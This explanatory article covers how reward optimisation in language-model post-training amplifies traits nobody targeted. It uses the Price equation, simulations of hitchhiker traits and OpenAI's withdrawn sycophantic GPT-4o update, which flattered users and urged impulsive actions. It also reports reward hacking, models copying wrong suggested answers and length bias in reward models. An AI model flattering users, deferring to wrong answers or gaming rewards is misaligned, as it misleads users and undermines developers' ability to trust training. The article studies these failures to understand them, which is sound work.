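# Outer misalignment and the amplification of unintended traits

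## What does it mean for optimisation to amplify a trait nobody asked for?

In its broad sense, optimisation is any process that compares options by a score and favours the ones that score higher. Breeding cattle for milk yield is optimisation, and so are competitive school admissions and the training of a neural network. The people who run such a process can rarely score what they want directly, so they score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. The process then works on the score alone, and the high scorers bring their other properties with them, including some that nobody would have chosen. AI researchers treat much of this problem under the heading of outer misalignment, which means a mismatch between the objective that developers use in training and what they want from the system. (The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this vocabulary circulates, gives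 "reward misspecification" as another name for it.)

A school that wants pupils who will do well in its lessons cannot observe that in advance, so it might rank applicants on a test of reasoning and vocabulary and admit the top quarter. Doing so might also favour short-sighted applicants. Williams, Hysi and colleagues (2017), in *Phenotypic and genotypic correlation between myopia and intelligence*, compared eyesight and intelligence-test results for 1,529 teenage twins from England and Wales, of whom 26.7% were short-sighted. The odds of short-sightedness were 1.56 times as high in the top quarter of scorers as in the bottom quarter. If 22 in every 100 of the lowest scorers were short-sighted (a made-up starting point), that ratio would give about 31 in every 100 of the highest. The link is weak, with a correlation of about 0.12, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the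 odds ratio of 1.08 to 2.25. Still, a school that selected pupils this way could expect short-sightedness to be somewhat more common among those it admitted than among all applicants, even though it never tested anyone's eyes.

A trait here is any property of the options that someone could measure, whether or not anyone does, such as short-sightedness in the school's applicants. For language models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines a trait by a function that gives a number to each pair of prompt and response, and the trait level as the average of that number over what the model produces. In the school, the trait level is the share of pupils who are short-sighted, and amplification is the rise in that share from the applicants to the admitted class. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process favours high scorers among the options it started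 with. A school that takes the top twentieth of applicants applies more pressure than one that takes the top quarter, and a school that admits by lottery applies none.

### How developers train a language model after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a policy, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Post-training changes those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning.

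Reinforcement learning is a loop. The model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, some procedure gives every response a reward (a number), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the higher-rated responses become likelier and the lower-rated ones less likely. Then the loop runs again with the altered model. In the version that Soubki and colleagues use, known as GRPO, the algorithm compares each response with the others to the same prompt. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a sum, and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each right answer stands 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. (The algorithm then rescales these differences by their spread.)

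The reward is one number for the whole response, so everything in a right answer gets the same upward push, including the arithmetic, the greeting, the layout and the phrasing. The upward and downward pushes on greetings tend to cancel if greetings are equally common in right and wrong answers, but greetings get a net upward push if they are more common in the right ones.

Rewards come mainly from two sources. Where a task has a verifiable answer, developers can use a checker, such as a set of tests for computer code or a program that verifies proofs. Where it has none, they usually train a reward model. People look at pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to assign numbers that predict their choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

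$$\hat P_x(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that about 88% of choices go to the higher-scoring response. Training a language model to score well on such a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers seldom let the model chase reward without restraint. They add a penalty for moving far from the base policy, the one the model had before this optimisation began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim for each prompt as

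$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. It is the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. It is 0 if the model has not changed, and about 0.19 if the model has gone from an even split between two responses to an 80–20 split. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for departing from the base policy. If we ignore the limits of real networks and training runs, this problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to the old one multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$. If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better-rated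 one ends with 73% of the probability at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$.

Best-of-N applies optimisation pressure without retraining the model. The developer draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A single draw has a 10% chance of being in the top tenth of responses by reward. The chance rises to 34% for the best of four and 81% for the best of sixteen, so N controls the strength of optimisation, as $\beta$ does in training.

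### Where the imprecision enters

This procedure can be imprecise in its objective, its measurement or its update. It helps to distinguish these because improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

An objective can leave out part of what its designers want. The school would like its pupils to be persistent and decent to one another, but it ranks them on reasoning and vocabulary. In one experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a small language model answered multiple-choice sums, and the prompt included an answer suggested by "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and it measured that without error. A designer would presumably also want the model to do the sum, but the reward did not distinguish a calculated answer from a copied one.

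An objective can also name the right thing but be measured badly. The update that OpenAI withdrew included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company wanted helpful responses, but later concluded that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable ones. A click records that a user liked an answer, which is imperfect evidence that the answer helped. Shapira and colleagues point out that the significance of such a bias depends on the type of reward. A checker that scores bad work above good work has a specification error, because a correct checker would tell the two apart. But a reward model that favours agreement may be accurately recording what raters prefer.

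The training update can also amplify a trait, because it changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt and so can affect more than the behaviour that earned the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures in a single "Nerdy" personality setting, and that mentions of goblins rose outside that setting too. Mismeasurement and the spread of the update both contributed. An update can also instil something that only coincided with the reward in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to red things, and its training score is the same either way.

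Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. Omissions and mismeasurements are outer alignment problems. The agent that seeks out red things is closer to what they call inner misalignment, a mismatch between the training objective and what the trained system has learned to pursue. Researchers dispute how clearly the two kinds of problem can be distinguished in practice.

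### Traits that earn score and traits that accompany it

Short-sightedness did not raise anyone's mark on the school's test, but some other traits the school didn't ask for do. An applicant who has learned to answer every multiple-choice question will score a little higher than an equally able one who leaves some blank, without being a better pupil. Both traits should be more common in the admitted class than among the applicants, but for different reasons.

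Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) explains that selection for a trait means that having the trait causes its bearers to do better, while selection of a trait means only that its bearers do better on average. He gives the example of a filter with round holes, into which someone pours round red marbles and square marbles of other colours. Only red marbles come out, but because the filter sorts by shape, there is selection for being round and only selection of being red.

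The distinction is causal, so one can in principle test it by changing the trait and leaving everything else alone. Repainting a marble does not change whether it goes through, and putting on glasses does not raise an applicant's marks. For a language model, one can add a compliment to a response and run the reward model again. If the score rises, the compliment itself is being rewarded. If the score stays the same, but complimentary responses still receive higher rewards on average, then compliments tend to accompany something else that raises the score.

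Soubki and colleagues simulated training in which a trait could accompany quality but was not itself rewarded. Their policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and each action had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of reward. They attached the trait to some of the actions, making it more common, less common or equally common among the good ones. Training made the trait more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality. They call a trait that changes in this way a hitchhiker trait. They distinguish hitchhiking, which needs no flaw in the reward, from reward hacking, in which a system exploits such a flaw to get a high score without doing the intended task.

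Soubki and colleagues, however, define a hitchhiker as any trait that the reward does not explicitly target, which includes traits that help earn the reward as well as those that merely accompany success. In their experiment with multiple-choice sums, models trained on suggested answers that were right half the time or more ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong ones had almost no effect by the end of training. Each question had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Copying suggestions that were right half the time therefore earned more reward than guessing, even though the reward did not explicitly target copying. Their introductory example, the long-tailed widowbird, raises the same difficulty. Males with long tails attract more mates, and Soubki and colleagues treat the tail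 as a sign of fitness that does not itself cause success. But in the 1982 field experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had higher mating success, as one would expect if the tail was at least partly responsible for that success.

How much the starting pool matters depends on the kind of trait. If round green marbles are added to the mixture, the output is no longer all red, even though the filter hasn't changed. Round marbles still pass, whatever their colour. Optimisation favours a trait that earns score wherever the options differ in it, but it increases a trait that merely accompanies score only as long as the two occur together in the available options.

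### What the claim covers

The claim is that selection on a proxy can make existing traits more or less common, whether or not anyone intended it. It does not cover the creation of new traits. In the exact solution for KL-penalised training, each response's new probability is its old one times a positive factor, so a response that started at zero stays there. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no action displayed could likewise neither rise nor fall. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure can amplify a bias but does not create it, and they look for the bias's source in the learned reward and the human preferences behind that reward.

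A working language model gives almost any string of words some minute probability, so whether a trait "exists" in it is a matter of degree. In practice, the trait counts as existing if it appears in the samples. The runs on multiple-choice sums drew 128 responses per update, so a trait present in one response out of 10,000 would appear in roughly one update in eighty. For most of the run, the reward would have no instance of the trait to act on. This limit also shifts during training, because each update changes the policy that produces the next samples, and a trait that was too rare to matter at the start may become more common.

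Amplified traits can be harmless, as most talk of goblins is, or even useful. If a model's habit of checking its work tends to accompany right answers, rewarding right answers could make that habit more common, and developers would be glad of it. But sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can be dangerous when the user has misunderstood the dose of a medicine.

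## When does selection raise a trait that it does not score?

A trait rises when responses that have it gain probability faster, on average, than responses that lack it. In 1970, George Price published an equation that makes this exact. It applies to any population whose members become more or less common, including a language model's responses, whether or not anyone scored the trait.

In an invented example, a model restates the question before answering in 20% of its responses to a maths problem. A checker that scores only the final answer passes 60% of the responses that restate the question and 50% of the others. Out of 1,000 responses, 200 restate the question, of which 120 pass, and 800 do not, of which 400 pass. If a developer discards the failures, 520 responses remain, and 120 of them, or about 23%, restate the question. The share has risen by about three percentage points, although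 the checker did not score restatement.

### Deriving the Price equation

Call each possible pair of prompt and response an output. Before an update, the model produces output $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the output has trait score $s_i$ (here, 1 if it restates the question and 0 if it doesn't). The trait level is the average score, $T=\sum_i q_i s_i$. After the update, the probability is $q_i'$ and the score is $s_i'=s_i+\Delta s_i$. The reweighting of the output is the ratio

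$$\omega_i=\frac{q_i'}{q_i},$$

so an output with $\omega_i=2$ has become twice as likely. The average of $\omega$ over the old outputs is always 1, because $\sum_i q_i\omega_i=\sum_i q_i'$ and the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now subtract the old trait level from the new one, and replace $q_i'$ with $q_i\omega_i$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta T &= \sum_i q_i' s_i' - \sum_i q_i s_i\\
&= \sum_i q_i\omega_i(s_i+\Delta s_i)-\sum_i q_i s_i\\
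&= \big(\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]\big)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].
\end{aligned}$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since $\omega$ averages 1, the bracket is the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$, and the result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta T=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}.$$

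*The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a paper on body mass in a wild bird population, starts from the fact that an average depends on how common each class of individual is and on the value within each class. The average can therefore change only if the classes become more or less common (selection) or if the values within them change (transmission).

In the maths example, each passing response has $\omega=1/0.52\approx1.92$ and each failing one has $\omega=0$. Passing responses that restate the question made up 12% of the original 1,000, so $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]=0.12\times1.92\approx0.231$. Subtracting the original 0.2 leaves a selection term of 0.031, which matches the count. The transmission term is zero because filtering did not rewrite any responses.

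The derivation divides by $q_i$, so every output that the new model can produce must have had some probability under the old one. Soubki and colleagues state this assumption when they derive the equation for language models. In biology, a population can gain immigrants, which have no ancestors in the old population. According to *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended the equation in 2008 to allow for them. Language models rarely need that extension, since almost no response starts with a probability of exactly zero.

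### The two terms in a language model

Whether a response restates the question depends only on its text, as do its length, its flattery and its use of the word "goblin". The same text has the same score on each of these traits no matter which checkpoint (saved version of the model) wrote it, so the transmission term is zero. Training can change the levels of these traits only by changing how likely the model is to write each text.

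Traits inside the model are different, because training can change how the model processes a text as well as how often it writes that text. Soubki and colleagues measured this in a two-billion-parameter model that they trained on school maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, and scored each response by a given feature's highest activation. To isolate transmission, they ran the same responses through an earlier and a later checkpoint and compared the scores.

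Five of the tracked features were associated with right answers before training began, and the other five with wrong answers. Transmission was on average 55.2% as large as the observed change for the first group but only 2.1% for the second, so nearly all of the change in the second group came from selection.

Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's average by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The average therefore fell even though training had favoured responses with this feature. The original estimates were imprecise because a few heavily weighted responses dominated them, making the 512 samples equivalent to only about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. But Soubki and colleagues repeated the measurement with fresh responses from both checkpoints and found the same signs for both effects in all three training runs.

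### From reward to reweighting

The Price equation relates the trait to the reweighting that took place, whatever caused it, and has no term for reward. Calculating the trait's change from the reward therefore requires a rule that turns rewards into reweightings. Shapira and colleagues supply this rule for the two forms of optimisation they analyse.

In the exact solution to KL-penalised training, the reweighting is $\omega=e^{\beta r}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy. The selection term then gives their theorem for the shift on a single prompt:

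$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[s]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(s,\,e^{\beta r}\right).$$

For a yes-or-no trait with base share $p$, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among responses with the trait and $m_0$ the average among responses without it. The shift becomes

$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},\qquad Z=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0.$$

In the maths example at $\beta=1$, a pass has weight $e\approx2.718$ and a failure has weight 1. So $m_1=0.6\times2.718+0.4=2.031$, $m_0=0.5\times2.718+0.5=1.859$ and $Z=0.2\times2.031+0.8\times1.859=1.894$. The shift is $0.16\times0.172/1.894\approx0.0145$, which raises the trait's share from 20% to about 21.5%. As a check, responses with the trait hold $0.2\times2.031=0.406$ of the total weight of 1.894, which is also about 21.5%.

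Under weak pressure there is a simpler approximation. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the shift is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)$. For a yes-or-no trait this is $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between responses with and without the trait, so a trait grows under weak pressure if the responses that have it earn more on average. The approximation gives a rise of $0.16\times0.10=1.6$ points in the example, slightly more than the exact 1.45. Shapira and colleagues show why such a difference appears. As $\beta$ increases, the trait grows at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the policy reached so far, not under the base policy. By $\beta=1$ the pass rates have risen to about 80% and 73%, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 7. (Under strong pressure a few extremely high rewards can outweigh the averages, and the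 direction can change.)

These covariances are computed within each prompt. Suppose a model always restates easy questions and never restates hard ones. Restatement will then correlate strongly with reward over the whole set, because easy questions get more right answers. But the probability of restatement, $p$, is either 0 or 1 on each question, so $p(1-p)$ is zero and the exact solution leaves the trait unchanged. An auditor who pooled all the responses and looked for traits that correlate with reward would wrongly flag restatement.

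Best-of-N uses ranks instead of exponential weights. Let $U$ be the fraction of base-policy responses that score no higher than a given response, so that the best response has $U=1$ and a middling one has $U=0.5$. If no two responses tie, the chance of picking a response from N draws is its base probability times $N\,U^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ draws must all score lower. The shift is therefore

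$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[s]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(s,\,U^{N-1}\right).$$

Suppose a trait's share rises steadily from 10% among the lowest-scoring responses to 30% among the highest, for an average of 20%. Best-of-4 raises the share to 26% and best-of-16 to about 29%. The maths checker produces many ties, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. Picking at random among the passing responses in a best-of-4 gives a share of about 22.7%.

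Best-of-N involves no approximation by the model, since the developer draws responses and keeps one. The KL result describes an ideal that training only approaches. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited model capacity and computing power could change the predicted amplification.

### Why an absent trait stays absent

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no trait. A covariance can always be written as a slope times a variance, so it is zero when the trait does not vary, however steep the slope. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, connects this decomposition with Darwin's argument that selection requires a trait to vary and the variation to be correlated with success.

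Selection changes the trait's share of responses, $p$, by moving probability between responses that have the trait and responses that lack it, so it needs both kinds. Two responses drawn at random differ in the trait with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 50%, 32% when $p$ is 20% and about 2% when $p$ is 1%. The probability is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, and selection then cannot change the trait's share.

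Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. When a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, it almost never endorses a user's mistaken belief, so $p$ is close to zero. Training then has very little agreement to amplify, even if the reward model prefers agreement.

Small $p$ protects less than this suggests, however. Dividing the new share of responses with the trait by the new share without it gives

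$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

so selection multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the trait is rare or common. In the example at $\beta=1$ the factor is about 1.09. A trait that starts at 1% gains less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice, but in relative terms it is growing faster than one that starts at 20%. Only a trait that is truly absent from the responses has no odds to multiply.

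### Repeated rounds

Keeping only the passing responses multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.5=1.2$, taking them from 0.25 to 0.3. If that happened every round, the odds after $n$ rounds would be $0.25\times1.2^n$. They would reach about 1.55 after 10 rounds and 9.6 after 20, so the share of responses with the habit would rise from 20% to 61% and then to 91%.

But running the checker again on the same 520 responses leaves the share at 23%, because they all pass again. Every response now gets the same reward, so the trait can no longer correlate with reward. Soft reweighting has the same limit. Applying the weight $e^{r}$ twice to the original pool is the same as applying $e^{2r}$ once, which gives a share of 22.4%. No number of repetitions can push the share past 23.1%, which is the share when the failures have zero probability.

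The effect therefore compounds only if the developer trains the model on the selected responses and has it write new ones, which must again include both passes and failures, with and without the trait. Responses with the trait must also keep passing more often than those without it. If training also teaches the model to answer correctly without restating the question, the pass rates with and without the trait might become 95% and 93%, which would reduce the factor from 1.2 to about 1.02.

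The table compares three versions of the example. In the middle row, the advantage halves each round, so the odds grow by 20%, then 10%, then 5%, and so on.

| Share of responses with the trait | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New responses, lasting advantage | 20% | 23% | 26% | 38% | 61% | 91% |
| New responses, advantage halves each round | 20% | 23% | 25% | 26% | 27% | 27% |
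| Same responses checked again | 20% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |

All three rows are identical after one round, so a developer can't use an initial measurement of the gap in reward to determine which row the model is on.

Real training renews some variation, since the model writes new responses to each batch of prompts, but it also tends to use variation up. In GRPO, a group of responses with identical rewards contributes no update. With groups of eight and the original pass rate of 52%, all eight rewards are identical less than 1% of the time. At a pass rate of 95%, they are identical about two thirds of the time, so most groups contribute no update.

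Researchers usually track this loss through entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over its options. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy often drops rapidly during training on checkable rewards. As the responses become more alike, comparing them becomes less informative and training stalls. The drop isn't inevitable. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives that making above-average responses more likely tends to reduce entropy, while making below-average ones less likely tends to increase it, provided that the model was already fairly likely to write the response. The developer's choice of updates therefore affects how long responses stay varied enough for selection to act on, presumably for hitchhiker traits as much as for the skill that the developer wants.

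### A simulation in which only quality earns reward

In a real model it is hard to be sure that a trait isn't contributing to the reward. Soubki and colleagues removed the doubt in their simulation, where the policy was a table of probabilities for 16 actions on each of 512 prompts. They drew each action's quality $z$, the only thing that affected its chance of reward, from a standard bell curve. To decide whether an action had the trait, they mixed its quality with random noise $\xi$:

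$$\text{trait present if}\quad \mu_p+\gamma z+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\xi>0.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how closely the trait is associated with quality, and the threshold $\mu_p$ gives the trait a starting prevalence of $p$. The policy began with equal probability on all 16 actions. GRPO then updated it 2,000 times, using 64 prompts per update and eight sampled actions per prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

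Soubki and colleagues kept the qualities the same in every setting and changed only $\gamma$ and $p$. Average reward therefore followed the same curve throughout, and any difference between the trait curves came from how they had assigned the trait. The rises and falls described earlier matched the sign of $\gamma$.

Some arithmetic indicates how far such a trait could go. Suppose that $p$ is 20% and $\gamma$ is 0.5, and that training ends with all the probability on the best action for each prompt. The best of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 1.77, and around 52% of actions that good would have the trait. With $\gamma=-0.5$ the figure would be about 3%. These are end points for the trait, since a policy that always takes the same action has no variation left. (Actual training could also settle on an action that is good but not the best.)

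The simulation also compared the trait's path with a reconstruction from the Price equation. The two curves coincide, but this is not evidence about training, because the equation is an identity and Soubki and colleagues could sum over all 8,192 prompt–action pairs exactly. For a language model, the selection term would have to be estimated from a sample. When the researchers tested such estimates in the simulation, the final error in the trait level was at most about half a percentage point with 64 or more samples per update, and as large as 2.4 points with fewer.

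This is good evidence that selection can raise a trait simply because the trait is associated with quality. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in practice, because the experimenters chose the association. The table also has separate probabilities for each prompt, so, unlike in a language model, an update on one prompt does not affect the others.

### Accounting and forecasting

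To use the Price equation on a real model, Soubki and colleagues sampled responses from one checkpoint. For each response, they calculated $\omega$, the next checkpoint's probability of writing exactly the same text divided by the first checkpoint's probability. In their experiment with suggested answers to multiple-choice sums, adding up the resulting covariances over 100 updates reproduced the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033, on a scale where 0 means the suggestion has no effect and 1 means the model always copies it. Because the method needs the later checkpoint, it can explain a change after an update but can't predict it beforehand.

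Biologists have argued for years about whether such an identity is useful. Gardner recounts that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but uninformative. Gardner replies that this explanation is exactly what a child learning the game needs. He values the equation because it defines selection in general, and he says that prediction requires a more specific model with its own assumptions. Both sides have a point, because a developer could not have used the equation to predict that the internal feature described above would fall, but would have misread why it fell without separating selection from transmission.

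*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* uses the example of songs passing from one generation of singers to the next to explain the obstacle to forecasting, which is that the covariance in this generation may be different in the next. Theorists call this dynamical insufficiency. However, *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out that when a population contains only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so one can run the equation forward without further assumptions about the distribution's shape. The top row of the table treats the maths example this way, with one type of response that restates the question and one that doesn't, each with a fixed pass rate. Actual responses within each group differ in other ways that affect whether they pass, and training changes the mix.

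In one version of the experiment on internal features, Soubki and colleagues prevented transmission by training only the layers above the one they measured. Features that initially went with right answers generally rose and those that went with wrong answers generally fell, so the starting correlation was a fair guide to direction. But the features levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of right answers in training continued to climb, from about 16% at the start to 63% after 20 updates. A straight-line forecast of the features from the first few updates would have been badly wrong.

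A forecast can't use the measured reweighting, so it has to rely on something available beforehand, such as the reward, and it can therefore be wrong. Theoretical work on entropy derives the change in entropy from the covariance between how likely the model was to choose each token (a word or part of a word) and how much better than average the resulting response scored. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared this covariance with the actual change in entropy during training and found only weak correlations. The paper suggests that this may be because the theory assumes a simpler update rule than the one developers use, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly derived that entropy should stay constant in its setting but observed that it changed. Entropy differs from a trait like restating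 the question, but any forecast of such a trait from rewards would depend on similar assumptions about the update.

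## Why would a score be linked to a trait its designers never chose?

Responses with a trait can receive a different average reward from responses without it for several reasons. The people judging the responses may like the trait. A reward model may use an easily detected feature of the text as a proxy for quality. The objective may omit something that competes with what it measures. A shortcut may often lead to answers that deserve their reward. Several of these causes can contribute to the gap for a single trait.

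### Raters who prefer agreement

In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Some of the model's responses will agree, and others will explain that muscle can't turn into fat. When people choose between two responses, their choice shows how they weigh agreement against correction only when one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them.

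Shapira and colleagues therefore measure the raters' bias on mixed pairs alone. For a prompt $x$, draw an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ from the base policy, and let $P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the mixed-pair bias is the average log-odds of that preference:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

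A Bradley–Terry model treats the difference in reward between two responses as the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other, so log-odds are the right unit. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, the log-odds are 0.41, and the reward model must score that response 0.41 higher to predict their choices. Averaging the log-odds over all pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response gives the gap in average reward between agreement and correction. The average log-odds exactly equal this gap if the reward model has unlimited data and capacity and if some set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences.

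Such scores may not exist, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still at least $B(x)-\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting preferences on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the gap is at most 0.22 below $B(x)$, so a uniform 60–40 preference for agreement would still give agreement the higher average reward.

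A majority preference for agreement is not enough by itself to make training increase agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat any correcting response 60% of the time, but the tenth endorses something so plainly dangerous that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of mixed comparisons, but the rare heavy losses lower $B(x)$ to −0.09. Under weak optimisation, training would make agreement slightly less common. At $\beta=1$, however, agreement would rise from an even split to about 57%, because the terrible response can lose no more than the probability it started with, while the other nine gain. The sign of $B(x)$ is therefore a guide to the effect of weak optimisation.

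This bias follows the user's opinion, whatever it is. It can be positive for a prompt that calls climate change a hoax and for one that takes the opposite view, so developers can't remove it by balancing the two sides of an issue in their data.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor responses that agree with the user. A rater who knows that the user is wrong may still prefer agreement because it feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Alternatively, the rater may share the user's mistake. In that case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

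Researchers tested how often existing reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from datasets on general knowledge, common misconceptions and maths, and wrote prompts in which the user either suggested an answer or disputed the model's previous answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses generated to support the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user disputed an earlier answer.

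If a reward model's scores were unrelated to agreement, it would score agreement above correction on about half the prompts. These reward models did so on 30–40%, so they tended to favour correction, but not dependably. That figure treats a tiny lead the same as a large one, and it may partly measure style. Instructions to support the user can produce warmer and more confident writing, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves no mistake to correct. Companies often use larger, private reward models, and their share could be higher or lower.

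### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When someone clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT, they are judging a response to their own prompt, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most bias. OpenAI used such clicks as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

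OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the rollback. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer one, dated 2 May, explained that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

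Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 1 point below correction, the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above, and the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%. The combined reward favours correction by 0.4. If a change raises the thumbs weight to 30%, correction still leads by 0.1. If a second change of the same size raises it to 40%, agreement leads by 0.2. A developer who tested either change alone would have found that the reward still favoured correction.

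The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, but none of the evaluations that the company used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version, and OpenAI went ahead. The measures that OpenAI lists for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and side-by-side preferences. If users tended to click in favour of agreeable answers in training, they would have done so in the trial too, so a good result there was weak evidence that the clicks were a sound reward.

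The case is consistent with biased feedback increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It reported no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. It also noted that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

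### Length as a stand-in for quality

Raters may want a thorough answer without caring about its length. But thorough answers tend to be longer, and a reward model learns only from which response raters chose, not from their reasons. Length is also easy to detect, while judging an explanation may require knowledge of the subject. The model can therefore predict raters' choices better by giving longer responses higher scores.

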